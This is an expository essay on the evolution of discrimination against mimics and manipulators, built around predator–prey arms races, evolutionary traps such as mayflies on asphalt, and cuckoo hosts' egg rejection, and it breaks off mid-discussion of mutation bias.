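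In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), the zoologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. They called this the *life–dinner principle*. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal, so selection acts more strongly on the rabbit. Dawkins also described the *rare-enemy effect*, which works the other way. If an enemy is rare enough, most of its potential victims never meet it, so their species evolves little defence against it.

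McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put both effects into one model. Each of $N_y$ predators attacks $a$ prey per year, and a share $p$ of attacks succeed. There are $N_x$ prey, which die from other causes at a rate $\mu_x$. The strength of selection on prey to escape is the proportional gain in lifespan from a small drop in $p$:

$$S_x = \frac{aN_y}{\mu_x N_x + a\,p\,N_y}$$

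Selection on the prey equals the share of prey deaths that the predator causes, divided by $p$. Selection on the predator equals the share of predator deaths that result from failed hunting, also divided by $p$. In the model, selection is therefore stronger on whichever side has the larger share of its deaths caused by their encounters. The severity of a single encounter matters only through its effect on those shares.

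Suppose there are 10,000 prey for every predator, and each predator attacks 100 times a year and succeeds half the time. Each predator then kills 50 prey a year. If other causes kill prey at a rate of 0.5 per year, predators cause about 1 percent of prey deaths. If hunger causes 30 percent of predator deaths, selection on the predator is about 30 times as strong, even though it loses only a meal when an attack fails.

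The model assumes constant populations and fitness proportional to lifespan. It also leaves out the real food a fish will miss if it becomes wary of glowing, wriggling things, a loss with no equivalent for a rabbit that runs faster. The model may therefore overstate how strongly selection favours resistance to a lure.

McLean and colleagues argue that other differences between predator and prey species easily override the life–dinner principle. In their model, the principle still holds when predators are numerous relative to prey, attack often and successfully, and can survive many failures.

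### Limits on mimics and manipulators

A mimic is protected only while it is rare. In the example with a break-even frequency of 6.3 percent, selection would favor a check that catches nine out of ten mimics once mimics spread beyond that level. If no such check evolved and mimics came to exceed 83 percent of the objects bearing the cue, the animal would do better to ignore the cue.

A mimic that does little harm can become much more common before a finer check is worthwhile. If being fooled does 1 unit of harm instead of 10, the check is worthwhile only when more than 43 percent of cue-bearing objects are mimics. Mimics of a valuable target can also become more common, because wrongly rejecting the target does more damage. We should therefore expect the most abundant mimics to be fairly harmless or to copy something very valuable to the animal.

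The difficulty of learning the better cue can also protect mimics. In *Signal categorization by foraging animals depends on ecological diversity* (Kikuchi, Dornhaus and colleagues, 2019), students hunted 36 virtual prey on a grid. Half the prey were good to eat. Attacking a good one earned one point, and attacking a bad one lost two. One trait, such as shape, identified good prey perfectly. Another, such as colour, had only two values and was right 78 percent of the time. A student who relied on the second trait alone would attack 14 good prey and 4 bad ones and score 6, compared with 18 for perfect discrimination.

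When the reliable trait had two values, students used it almost exclusively. With four values they used it less, and with eight they relied more on the cruder trait. But when there were eight values and a few prey types were much more common than the rest, students used the reliable trait more again. They mainly learned to recognise the most abundant good prey and avoided most of the others.

Students accepted misleading stimuli because the better rule was hard to learn in a short training session that allowed at most 18 attacks. Rarity cannot explain it, since misleading stimuli made up 22 percent of prey with the attractive value of the crude trait. An animal with a lifetime of practice might learn all eight values, and a species could evolve an inherited response to them. The result applies most directly to young or inexperienced predators in places with many kinds of prey.

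A manipulator's signal also has to suit its victim's senses. Biologists have often suggested that cuckoo chicks beg from their foster parents with supernormal calls. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) tested this by playing cuckoo calls to barn swallows, which common cuckoos seldom use as hosts. The calls did not increase feeding by either parent, and males fed their young less often. Barn swallows may have met too few cuckoos to evolve a defence, but cuckoos have also had little opportunity to evolve calls that work on barn swallows. An exaggerated signal that works on one host can therefore fail on another, even without any special resistance.

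### When the environment fills with misleading stimuli

People can make a misleading stimulus common within a few generations. This can create an evolutionary trap, a term the biologists Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman used in 2002. An *ecological trap* is an evolutionary trap in which the bad choice is a habitat, as when a mayfly lays her eggs on asphalt.

The break-even formula suggests that selection should favour escape almost at once. A mayfly that rejects a stretch of water by mistake can look for another, so she faces only the extra risk of searching. Suppose that each new search carries a 5 percent risk of dying before she lays. A wrongful rejection then loses her 0.05 of a clutch on average, while avoiding asphalt saves 0.95. If a second check, such as touching the surface, catches 90 percent of asphalt, wrongly rejects 1 percent of water and needs no upkeep, it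 is worth making once about one surface in 1,700 is asphalt. Adult mayflies live very briefly, so the risk may be higher, but even at 30 percent the break-even frequency of asphalt is below half a percent.

If a tenth of the shiny surfaces that mayflies meet are asphalt, females without the check lose 10 percent of their clutches. Females with it lose less than 2 percent, which makes them about 9 percent fitter. A gene for the check that started at one copy in 10,000 would need about 100 generations to reach half of the population. For a species with one generation a year, that is about a century, roughly as long as asphalt roads have been common.

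This estimate assumes that the gene already exists. If it doesn't, a suitable mutation has to arise first. Mayflies arriving from streams without roads would also keep bringing in genes for the old response. Meanwhile the population might shrink, though not necessarily by 10 percent a generation, since the surviving larvae may have more food.

A shrinking population can make some traps worse. Suppose a bird prefers a kind of field where farm machinery destroys every nest, and these fields hold 100 territories. With 1,000 pairs competing for territories, 10 percent end up in the trap; with only 200 pairs, half do. Selection for escaping the trap becomes stronger as the population shrinks, but the population is also closer to extinction and more affected by drift.

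Red-bellied black snakes appear to have evolved partly out of a trap. Cane toads, introduced to Australia in 1935, are poisonous to many native snakes that eat frogs. In 2006 Ben Phillips and Richard Shine reported that black snakes from areas with toads were less willing to eat them, and more resistant to their poison, than black snakes from areas without toads. These differences had arisen in fewer than 23 snake generations. Individual experience is an unlikely explanation, because Phillips and Shine could not teach inexperienced snakes to avoid toads, and repeated small doses of poison did not make snakes more resistant.

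Adapting to the toads may have been easier for snakes than adapting to asphalt would be for mayflies. The toads were common and deadly, and a snake that refused them could usually eat something else. Snakes could also evolve either to avoid the toads or to survive eating them, whereas mayflies can't evolve eggs that hatch on a dry road.

Researchers could look for a similar change in mayflies by collecting eggs from streams beside old roads and from streams far from any road. They would raise both groups under the same conditions and let the adults choose between water and shiny black plastic. If the roadside mayflies avoided the plastic more often than the others but accepted water just as readily, they would probably have evolved a finer check. If they avoided both more often, they would only have become less willing to respond to polarised light.

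## Testing the account on birds that raise cuckoos

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of small songbirds, which then raise the chick. These hosts offer the best test of the cost-benefit account because the misleading stimulus, the cuckoo egg, occurs naturally, researchers can count cuckoo eggs by checking nests, and both kinds of error reduce the number of young the host raises. The target is the host's own egg, and the response is to keep an egg in the nest. A host that keeps a cuckoo egg makes a false alarm, and one that throws out its own egg makes a miss.

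A female cuckoo takes one egg from a host's nest, lays her own in its place and leaves within ten seconds. Her egg usually hatches first. The chick, still naked and blind, pushes everything else out of the nest, and the hosts feed it for about five weeks. Many cuckoos lay *mimetic* eggs, which resemble those of the host they specialise in.

Cuckoos do seem to be the reason hosts reject odd eggs. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, points out that songbirds rarely reject odd eggs if they nest in holes that a cuckoo can't enter, or if they feed their young on seeds, which don't suit a cuckoo chick.

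### When a reed warbler should reject an egg

In 1996 Nicholas Davies, Michael Brooke and Alex Kacelnik calculated how common cuckoo eggs must be before a reed warbler gains by rejecting mimetic ones. Davies and Brooke had been putting model eggs into reed warbler nests at Wicken Fen, a wetland in Cambridgeshire, since 1985. The models were resin, the size and weight of a real cuckoo egg, and the mimetic ones were pale green with heavy green spots. The researchers scored a model as rejected if it disappeared or the birds deserted the nest, and as accepted if the birds were still incubating it six days after completing the clutch.

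According to Davies, the warblers threw out their own eggs and kept the model egg in 30 percent of rejections. In the other 70 percent, they removed the model but cracked an average of 0.5 of their own eggs each time.

An average clutch has four eggs, and the cuckoo takes one of them. A warbler that correctly rejects the cuckoo egg therefore has 3 − 0.5, or 2.5, eggs left. One that rejects the wrong egg ends up with nothing, because the cuckoo hatches and destroys the rest. In a nest with no cuckoo egg, a warbler that makes a mistake throws out 1.2 of its own eggs on average, leaving 2.8. Davies and his colleagues assumed that such mistakes also happen 30 percent of the time. The surviving eggs are then:

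| | No cuckoo egg in the nest | Mimetic cuckoo egg in the nest |
|---|---|---|
| Warbler accepts everything | 4 | 0 |
| Warbler tries to reject | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 3.64 | 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.75 |

If $q$ is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, trying to reject is better when

$$1.75\,q + 3.64\,(1-q) > 4\,(1-q), \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{0.36}{0.36+1.75} \approx 0.17$$

This is the earlier break-even formula without upkeep. Davies rounds 3.64 down to 3.6, which moves the threshold to 19 percent. The 1996 paper gave a range of 19 to 41 percent. The upper figure is probably for a warbler that loses 1.2 eggs from every nest without a cuckoo egg, since its threshold would be 1.2/2.95, or 41 percent.

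At Wicken Fen, cuckoos laid in 22 percent of nests in 1985 and 9 percent in 1986, compared with an average of 6 percent for Britain. Reed warblers should therefore usually accept mimetic eggs, and they accepted 97 percent of the mimetic models and 81 percent of real cuckoo eggs.

The agreement is encouraging, but it depends heavily on how often warblers make mistakes in nests without a cuckoo egg. If that rate were 10 percent instead of 30, the threshold would fall to about 6 percent, and the average British reed warbler would do about equally well either way.

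Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, treated this error rate as unknown and calculated how high it could be before rejection stopped paying. In her model, a mistake removes one egg. If a warbler lays $x$ eggs, rejects a share $r$ of cuckoo eggs and breaks $b$ of its own each time, the highest error rate at which rejection still pays is

$$e^* = \frac{q\,r\,(x-1-b)}{1-q}$$

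With four eggs, $r$ at 0.19 and $b$ at 0.3, this comes to 0.0052, or about one nest in 190, when cuckoos lay in 1 percent of nests. A warbler that made mistakes more often than that would do better to accept every egg. When cuckoos lay in 9 percent of nests, the limit rises to about one nest in 20. So where cuckoos are rare, even a very careful bird may lose more by rejecting eggs than by accepting them all.

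### What changes when the host sees a cuckoo

A cuckoo at the nest makes a cuckoo egg more likely, so seeing one should make hosts reject more eggs, even though the eggs look the same as before. Researchers tested this by placing a stuffed cuckoo on the nest before adding a model egg that resembled the hosts' own. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* (Thorogood and Davies 2013) reports that in 1985 and 1986, warblers rejected 1 of 25 model eggs without this warning and 9 of 23 with it. Davies gives a higher rejection rate after the warning, 56 percent, perhaps from a different set of trials.

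For the sight of a cuckoo to raise the chance of a cuckoo egg from 6 percent to the 19 percent threshold set by the payoffs, a warbler must be about four times as likely to see a cuckoo when its nest contains a cuckoo egg as when it doesn't. Seeing a cuckoo doesn't have to be a certain sign of an egg, and it isn't, since cuckoos also visit nests just to inspect them. If all warblers had the same information and payoffs, either all or none should switch to rejecting. Only some did, so they probably differ in how well they know their eggs or how likely they think a cuckoo egg is.

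The same effect may occur without a dummy. *Conditional host responses to Cuckoo Cuculus canorus parasitism* (Øien, Moksnes and colleagues, 1999) describes films of real cuckoos laying in 14 reed warbler nests in the Czech Republic. The hosts gave alarm calls at ten nests and later rejected the egg at five of them. At the other four nests, the hosts apparently missed the cuckoo, and all four accepted the egg. This is too few nests to rule out chance.

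The warning had no effect where cuckoos rarely or never laid in reed warbler nests. Lindholm put a stuffed cuckoo on nests at Llangorse Lake in Wales, where she knew of no cuckoo eggs in 329 nests, and at Pannel Valley in England, where cuckoos had laid in 0.3 percent of nests. Warblers at both sites rejected model eggs no more often than usual. At Llangorse, she also kept a stuffed cuckoo in the reeds for hours each day and played cuckoo calls, but this had no effect either.

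The theory predicts this if the birds start out expecting few cuckoo eggs. When only 1 percent of nests contain one, a cuckoo sighting would have to be 23 times as likely at those nests as at others to justify rejection. But the birds may not have recognised the cuckoo as a threat, or may have noticed that the dummy was fake.

### As the cuckoos disappeared

A long decline in cuckoos at Wicken Fen provided a further test. In 1998, Brooke, Davies and David Noble reported the first part of the decline, and Thorogood and Davies later extended the record to 2012. Most of the experiments in these studies used *non-mimetic* model eggs, either plain blue or pale with brown speckles, which look quite unlike a reed warbler's eggs.

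| | Nests with a cuckoo egg | Non-mimetic models rejected | Mimetic models rejected | Mimetic models rejected after the host saw a dummy cuckoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | 22–24% in 1985, 9% in 1986 | 31 of 42 (74%) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| 1997 | 2–6% in 1995–97 | 32 of 126 (25%) | 6 of 39 (15%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| 2012 | 1% | 11 of 59 (19%) | 3 of 26 (12%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

(The abstract of the 2013 paper gives a fall from 61 to 11 percent for non-mimetic eggs, which doesn't match these counts.)

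Nearly all of the fall came before 1997, and the later change is small enough to be due to chance. The share of pairs that mobbed a dummy cuckoo also fell, from over 90 percent to less than half. The warblers had probably not become less aggressive in general, because their mobbing of jays and sparrowhawks did not change noticeably, though those samples were small.

Warblers were also more likely to reject an egg when cuckoos were laying in more of the nests around them. Thorogood and Davies fitted a curve in which each extra 10 percentage points of parasitism roughly doubled the odds of rejection. Other European populations of reed warblers followed a curve of almost the same steepness. The 1985–86 data alone showed a relationship in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance.

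### Flexible behaviour or evolution

Rejection could have declined because individual warblers adjusted to the lower risk, or because birds with an inherited tendency to reject left fewer descendants. Brooke, Davies and Noble used a genetic model to argue that the fall was too fast for selection alone. A rough calculation supports them. In the payoff table, a warbler that tries to reject loses at most 9 percent of its eggs compared with one that accepts everything, and it loses that much only when there are no cuckoos. Under the simplest kind of inheritance, that disadvantage would take about 22 generations to reduce the share of rejectors from 74 to 25 percent. The actual fall took about 11 years, and cuckoos were still laying in some nests, which would have made the disadvantage smaller.

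Immigration could have changed the population faster than selection did, but there is no obvious source of many birds born to accept cuckoo eggs, because reed warblers breed an average of 47 kilometres from where they hatched and their populations differ little genetically.

Individual birds can change their defences. Davies and Welbergen, in *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism*, let reed warblers watch their neighbours mob a dummy. Those that saw neighbours mob a cuckoo then mobbed cuckoos more on their own territory, but did not mob parrots more. Great reed warblers, a closely related species, were more likely to eject an egg that closely resembled their own if they had already found a non-mimetic egg in the nest. *Cuckoo Hosts Fine-Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* (2025) also reports that hosts adjust their rejection after such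 an experience.

Lindholm tried the most direct test by moving 35 warblers from Wicken Fen to Llangorse to see whether they became more lenient. She later found only two of their nests. Both pairs accepted the model egg, but two nests are too few to support a conclusion. Flexible behaviour is still a much better explanation for reed warblers. It may not hold for other hosts, since gray catbirds and American robins appear to inherit their tendency to reject foreign eggs.

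### Learning which eggs are one's own

A host that rejects odd eggs has to know what its own eggs look like. Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1992), in *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age*, argued that many hosts accept cuckoo eggs because they are young and still learning this. They followed 65 great reed warbler nests with real cuckoo eggs near Nagano in Japan. Cuckoos had laid the eggs in 51 of the nests, and the researchers had placed them in the other 14. The warblers rejected 39 of the eggs and accepted 26.

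Yearling females often keep ragged tail feathers from their first plumage. Of 19 females with such feathers, 13 accepted the cuckoo egg, compared with 9 of 30 without them. Rejection also fell from 87 percent of cuckoo eggs early in the season to 30 percent in the middle, when more of the breeding birds were young. The feathers are an imperfect guide to age, but mistakes in ageing the birds would tend to hide a real difference rather than create a false one.

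Lotem and his colleagues attributed the difference to variation among a female's own eggs. A young female who learned only the appearance of her first egg might throw out her third because it was slightly darker. She therefore does better to accept every egg in her first clutch and learn the full range of her eggs' appearance. If a cuckoo has laid in that clutch, she may learn to accept cuckoo eggs too, perhaps for life. But when cuckoo eggs are rare, this will happen to few females, and slow learning will often keep the rest from throwing out their own eggs.

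Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1995) tested the learning part of the argument in *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution*. In one experiment, they took each egg from some females on the morning it was laid and left one painted dark brown in its place, so these females hardly saw their own eggs. Other females saw their clutch normally until the fifth morning, when the researchers swapped in a single brown egg. In a second experiment, they let some females incubate their own eggs for several days, removed the eggs, and then put a painted egg in each female's next nest. In both experiments, a female's earlier exposure to her own eggs affected which eggs she rejected.

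Clutches also varied more among younger females, so they had more to learn. 94 percent of females could reject an egg that looked very different from their own, which suggests that few were incapable of rejection.

Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014), in *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, found the same age difference in Hungary, where cuckoos lay in about 64 percent of great reed warbler nests. First-time breeders rarely rejected foreign eggs, while older birds rejected them more often and became stricter as they laid their clutch. But older birds have also seen more cuckoos, so knowledge of their own eggs may not fully explain the difference.

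The Hungarian result supports the role of learning but is hard to reconcile with Lotem's argument about fitness losses. Most nests there contain cuckoo eggs, so a first-time breeder will probably learn the wrong egg, and slow learning should be a poor strategy. Immigration from areas with fewer cuckoos may explain why slow learning persists.

### Why hosts feed the chick

Reed warblers that would reject a blue egg will feed a cuckoo chick until it is several times their own weight. Davies knew of no common cuckoo host that rejected the chick. The hosts respond to the chick's begging calls, not just its size. When Davies, Rebecca Kilner and Noble put a single blackbird or song thrush chick of the same weight in a reed warbler nest, the hosts fed it less than they fed a cuckoo chick. When a loudspeaker beside it played a cuckoo chick's rapid begging calls, they fed it as much. Recordings of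 a whole brood of reed warblers worked equally well. The cuckoo's call therefore seems to imitate the sound of several hungry chicks, which the hosts use as a cue to how much food the nest needs.

In 1993 Lotem proposed a reason why hosts do not learn to recognise chicks the way they learn to recognise eggs. A host that found a cuckoo egg in its first clutch would also see its own eggs and learn to accept both. But a cuckoo chick is soon alone in the nest. If a host's first brood was parasitised and it learned from that brood, it would learn to recognise only the cuckoo, and would then reject its own young for the rest of its life.

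Some simple algebra shows how strong this argument is. Suppose a host raises $n$ broods in its life, a share $q$ of them contain a cuckoo, and rejecting a cuckoo chick recovers a fraction $b$ of a brood, for example by leaving time to nest again. Compared with a host that accepts every chick, a host that learns from its first brood can expect to lose and gain the following numbers of broods:

$$\text{loss} = q\,(1-q)\,(n-1) \qquad\qquad \text{gain} = (1-q)\,q\,b\,(n-1)$$

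The loss occurs when the first brood is a cuckoo and later ones are not, and the gain occurs when the first brood is the host's own and a later one is a cuckoo. Everything except $b$ cancels, so learning is beneficial only if $b$ is greater than 1. The host would have to recover more than a whole brood by rejecting the chick, which is very unlikely because the cuckoo has already killed the host's young. The conclusion holds however common cuckoos are.

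The argument assumes that hosts learn only from their first brood and have no inherited idea of what a chick should look like. These assumptions can't both hold for every host, because superb fairy-wrens in Australia reject cuckoo chicks, though they have no defence against cuckoo eggs. *Learned recognition of brood parasitic cuckoos in the superb fairy-wren Malurus cyaneus* (Langmore, Feeney and colleagues, 2012) reports that females are better at rejecting cuckoo chicks once they have raised a brood, and that they take account of whether adult cuckoos are nearby. It also cites two reports of chick rejection that other researchers published in 2010.

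Experience seems to help fairy-wrens reject cuckoo chicks, so learning probably plays some part. It isn't clear whether females learn to recognise their own chicks or to notice when cuckoos are nearby. A female that relied partly on an inherited cue, or could correct what she learned from her first brood, would avoid the lifelong loss in Lotem's argument. His explanation can therefore still be right for reed warblers, but it doesn't rule out chick rejection in all hosts.

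### What a rejection rate can tell us

Most of these studies measure how often a host rejects an egg and treat acceptance as a sign that it did not recognise the egg as foreign. In *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems*, Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020) object that a host may recognise a foreign egg and keep it anyway. They list 17 sets of observations in which researchers assessed recognition separately from rejection, usually by filming whether the bird pecked or touched the egg or how long it inspected the clutch. In eight of these, at least some hosts accepted eggs they had apparently recognised.

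At Llangorse and Pannel Valley, Lindholm saw some warblers grip the reeds and hammer at a model egg up to 100 times in half an hour, yet birds that pecked were as likely to accept the egg as to reject it. At Wicken Fen, birds that pecked went on to reject the egg. The hardness of the models was part of the reason Llangorse warblers accepted them, since these birds rejected real eggs painted brown more often than solid models. A low rejection rate for models may therefore partly reflect how much effort the birds will make to remove an egg they can't puncture.

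This criticism does not undermine the cost-benefit account, which is about what the host does with an egg. A bird that recognises an odd egg but keeps it because cuckoos are rare may be making the best choice.

The clearest example comes from Daurian redstarts in north-eastern China, which start breeding before the cuckoos arrive. *Egg-Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which every female that recognised a foreign egg ejected it when the risk from cuckoos was high, but half of those that recognised one kept it when there was no risk. Since all of these females had recognised the egg, the difference must lie in their decision whether to eject it.

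In their own experiment, Zheng and colleagues filmed 96 females after adding a model cuckoo egg. Females that inspected the clutch more often were more likely to peck the model, which the researchers took as a sign of recognition, but were no more likely to eject it. Some females probably recognized the egg without being filmed pecking it, since only 70 pecked it during the two hours of filming and 80 eventually ejected it. The paper's breakdown of what those 70 did next covers only 28 of them, so we can't tell from it how often recognition led to ejection.

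Ruiz-Raya and Soler also question the assumption that hosts reject whatever differs most from their own eggs. Some thrushes reject brown eggs and keep blue ones, even when both differ equally from their own. A researcher who tested such a bird only with blue eggs would wrongly conclude that it had a very lenient threshold. This bias is not universal. *Geographical Variation in Egg Rejection by Azure-Winged Magpies (Cyanopica cyanus) Across China* (2025) found that these magpies rejected red and blue eggs at similarly high rates.

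*Divergent Egg-Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green-Backed Tit* (2026) reports that green-backed tits treat foreign eggs differently during laying and incubation, so researchers who test at different stages may get different rejection rates from the same birds.

### Equilibrium or lag

The explanation so far, which biologists call the *equilibrium* view, is that hosts accept cuckoo eggs because rejecting them would do more harm on average. The biologist Stephen Rothstein proposed instead that many hosts accept the eggs because of *evolutionary lag*, meaning that they would do better to reject them, but the necessary mutation has not arisen or has not had time to spread.

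Rothstein studied hosts of the brown-headed cowbird, a North American bird that lays in the nests of many species. Cowbird eggs usually look very different from the host's, so hosts should rarely confuse the two. Davies compared 51 hosts of cowbirds with 58 hosts of cuckoos. Among the cowbird hosts, 53 percent rejected fewer than a quarter of the eggs that didn't mimic their own, compared with 26 percent of the cuckoo hosts. Only 5 of the cowbird hosts had intermediate rejection rates, compared with 17 of the cuckoo hosts.

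Evolutionary lag could explain both differences. Cowbirds have spread through North America over the past two centuries as people cleared the forests, so many of their hosts are new. Cowbirds also tend to lay in a larger share of nests than cuckoos do, so once a mutation for rejecting their eggs appears in a host species, it should spread quickly and leave few species in which only some birds reject.

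To estimate how quickly the mutation would spread, suppose that a bird with it saves 2.7 of its four eggs in each parasitised nest and never rejects its own, while other birds lose the whole clutch. If parasites lay in 30 percent of nests, the mutation would need about 36 generations to go from one bird in 10,000 to half the population. If they lay in 5 percent, it would need about 260. Many cowbird hosts raise some of their own young beside the cowbird, so the mutation would spread more slowly among them.

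The equilibrium view can also explain why some species accept foreign eggs and others reject them. In a model by the biologist Fugo Takasu, the hosts that suffer most evolve rejection first. This reduces the number of cowbirds, and the remaining hosts then meet too few cowbird eggs for rejection to benefit them. Rejection is also difficult or risky for some hosts. A bird with a small bill may be unable to remove a thick-shelled cowbird egg without deserting its nest. Great spotted cuckoos destroy the clutches of magpies that eject cuckoo eggs, and those magpies then accept cuckoo eggs more often.

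Several kinds of evidence can separate the two views. If acceptance is a response to present risks, hosts that accept should become stricter when the risk of parasitism rises, as reed warblers and redstarts do. If acceptance depends on learning, it should be concentrated among young birds, as it is in Nagano. If a species lacks the ability to reject, its members should accept regardless of their age or what they have seen. If lag is responsible, species with a long history of parasitism should have better defences than new hosts that suffer equally.

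Hosoi and Rothstein made that last comparison for cowbirds. Old hosts, which live in grassland and scrub, rejected more often than new hosts from the forest, even after allowing for how many young each species loses to a cowbird. Among the old hosts, but not the new ones, species that lost more young also rejected more often. This pattern is hard to explain if all these species are at equilibrium, and Davies considers it perhaps the most convincing evidence for lag.

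Øien and colleagues raised a different objection to the equilibrium explanation. Among the Czech reed warblers they studied, accepting a cuckoo egg always did far more harm than rejecting it. But if they compared only nests with cuckoo eggs, they left out the eggs that a stricter bird would lose in nests without one. Those losses are why acceptance can be better on average.

Each explanation is probably right for some species. The evidence favors equilibrium for reed warblers and great reed warblers, and lag for many new cowbird hosts. Lag is also the better explanation for the dunnock, a common cuckoo host in Britain. Dunnocks lay plain turquoise eggs but accept cuckoo eggs that are pale brown with dense spots, even though cuckoos use their nests about as often as those of species that reject. Even if cuckoos laid in only 2 percent of dunnock nests, Lindholm's formula implies that dunnocks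 able to reject every cuckoo egg would gain by doing so, unless they also threw out one of their own in more than about one nest in 18. The eggs look so different that dunnocks are unlikely to make mistakes that often.

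## Checking explanations that do not rest on costs and benefits

Dunnocks probably accept cuckoo eggs because they have not yet evolved a defence. Other animals may also rely on crude cues for reasons unrelated to the drawbacks of a finer check. These reasons are easy to overlook when a cost-benefit explanation seems to fit.

### Costs chosen after the fact

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that many claims of adaptation were "just-so stories". Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) repeat the warning in *Simple heuristics and rules of thumb*. They recall the Victorian habit of finding a use for every resemblance, which led to pictures of pink flamingos camouflaged against pink sunsets.

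Almost any threshold is optimal for some choice of losses, and the same is true of d′ in the model of costly discrimination. The optimum depends on $A$ and $B$, the frequency-weighted harms of false alarms and misses, and on $k$, the loss from each unit of d′. An animal that accepts 90 percent of targets and 20 percent of non-targets is at its optimum if $A$ is 3.6 times $k$ and $B$ is 5.7 times $k$. An animal that discriminates much less well, accepting 60 percent of targets and 40 percent of non-targets, is also at its optimum if $A$ and $B$ are both about 2.6 times $k$. Someone who had not measured $A$, $B$ or $k$ could therefore call either animal perfectly adapted.

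The model's best cut-off always lies between the two averages, so an animal that maintains a sense for only one task should accept fewer than half of the non-targets. A false-alarm rate of 80 percent in such a sense would count against the model, at least in the version where every unit of d′ costs the same. But most senses have several uses, so this test will rarely be decisive.

Researchers can more often check whether the animal already makes fine discriminations with the same organ. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe how Niko Tinbergen did this with the bee-hunting wasp *Philanthus triangulum*. He hung models from a thread and found that a hunting wasp first notices a smallish moving object, then approaches from downwind to check its scent, and finally jumps on it. A dead bee with the right smell attracted no interest unless it moved. Hunting wasps stopped to smell moving objects that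 looked very unlike a bee, yet homing wasps recognised landmarks around their burrows with great precision.

Poor eyesight therefore can't explain the hunting wasp's crude visual cue. An economic explanation is still possible, because the scent check catches visual mistakes, so each one wastes only a short flight. That explanation would be less plausible if wasps often carried home useless objects that a second look would have ruled out.

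A failed prediction should also count against the explanation, even though researchers can usually repair the explanation. Early models of diet choice predicted that as food became more plentiful, an animal would switch abruptly from eating everything to eating only the best items. Experiments usually found a gradual change. Researchers then proposed that the animals made discrimination errors, or had to learn how common each food was. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer accept such repairs if the added assumption leads to a further prediction that someone tests independently.

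### When the environment has changed too recently

An animal may use a crude cue because the cue worked well until recently. This is lag, and its plausibility depends on how fast a better detector could have spread. If a gene starts at frequency $p_0$ and has an advantage of $s$, the number of generations it needs to reach half of the population is roughly

$$T = \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

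A gene that starts at one copy in 10,000 and gives an advantage of 1 percent takes about 920 generations to reach a frequency of 50 percent. In the invented jewel beetle example, a male who never mistook a bottle for a female had an advantage of about 0.5 percent over other males. A gene for that ability would take about 1,800 generations, far longer than beer bottles have littered Australian roadsides.

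If the gene doesn't exist yet, the population also has to wait for it to arise. Suppose one gene copy in a million mutates to the better version each generation, again with an advantage of 1 percent. About one in 50 of these mutations will spread rather than be lost by chance. In an effective population of 10,000, the first successful mutation takes about 2,500 generations to appear and another 1,000 to reach half of the population. In a population of a million, it takes about 25 generations to appear and another 1,450 or so to reach half. The wait for the right mutation therefore makes up most of the lag in a rare species but little of it in a common one.

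Lag implies that a finer detector would raise fitness today but would not have done so in the past. So it is not enough to show that an animal is fooled by something new. If bottles are so rare that checking for them still wouldn't raise the beetle's fitness overall, lag does not explain its mistake.

Laboratory experiments can create a similar mismatch. In some, animals take a small amount of food at once rather than wait for a larger amount, even when waiting would bring them more food in the long run. Stephens and Anderson showed in 2001 that maximising short-term gain works well when an animal is deciding whether to leave a patch of food, a choice it faces constantly in the wild. So before calling a rule defective, researchers should test it on the problem it evolved to solve. If it fails there too, recent change can't explain the failure.

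The best evidence for evolutionary lag comes from comparing populations or species that have been exposed to the new conditions for different lengths of time, as with cowbird hosts and Australian black snakes.

### When no mutation offers the better detector

Economic models usually assume that a population has the genetic variation selection needs. Turner and colleagues, for example, assume that the quality of an animal's senses and its threshold vary genetically and independently of each other, so a population can always move toward higher fitness. A real population may lack this variation. An organism's *genotype* is its genetic make-up, and its *phenotype* is the body and behaviour that result. According to *Predicting phenotype transition probabilities via conditional algorithmic probability approximations*, the relation between genotype and phenotype limits which phenotypes evolution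 can reach.

The classic anatomical example is a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck, loops round the aorta and comes back up. A direct route would be far shorter, but all mammals inherit the loop. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer remark that nobody knows how often the same thing happens with cognitive traits.

The bushcricket's ear suggests a possible non-economic explanation for relying on a crude cue. Römer and Krusch found that the ear becomes less sensitive in response to loud sounds. A female's brain therefore registers only the loudest male nearby, or two males if a different one is loudest in each ear. She heads for the one that sounds loudest, who is usually the closest. A mutation that made her brain better at comparing males would do little good without a change in the ear as well, because the ear filters out most males before the brain can compare them. Nobody has established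 whether her rule is a good one, so an economic explanation is also possible.

The direct test for missing genetic variation is to breed animals for the discrimination they lack. If discrimination improves within a few generations, the variation was already there. If a large, genetically diverse stock shows no improvement after many generations, missing variation becomes the likely explanation, although a rare mutation could still turn up later. The stock has to be diverse because a few dozen animals from one site may lack genes that are common elsewhere in the species.

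### When simple solutions turn up more often

Mutation may produce a simple detector much more often than a complex one, even if it can produce both. Many genotypes can lead to the same phenotype, and *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* calls the set of all such genotypes the phenotype's *neutral set*. The larger this set, the more likely a random genotype is to produce that phenotype.

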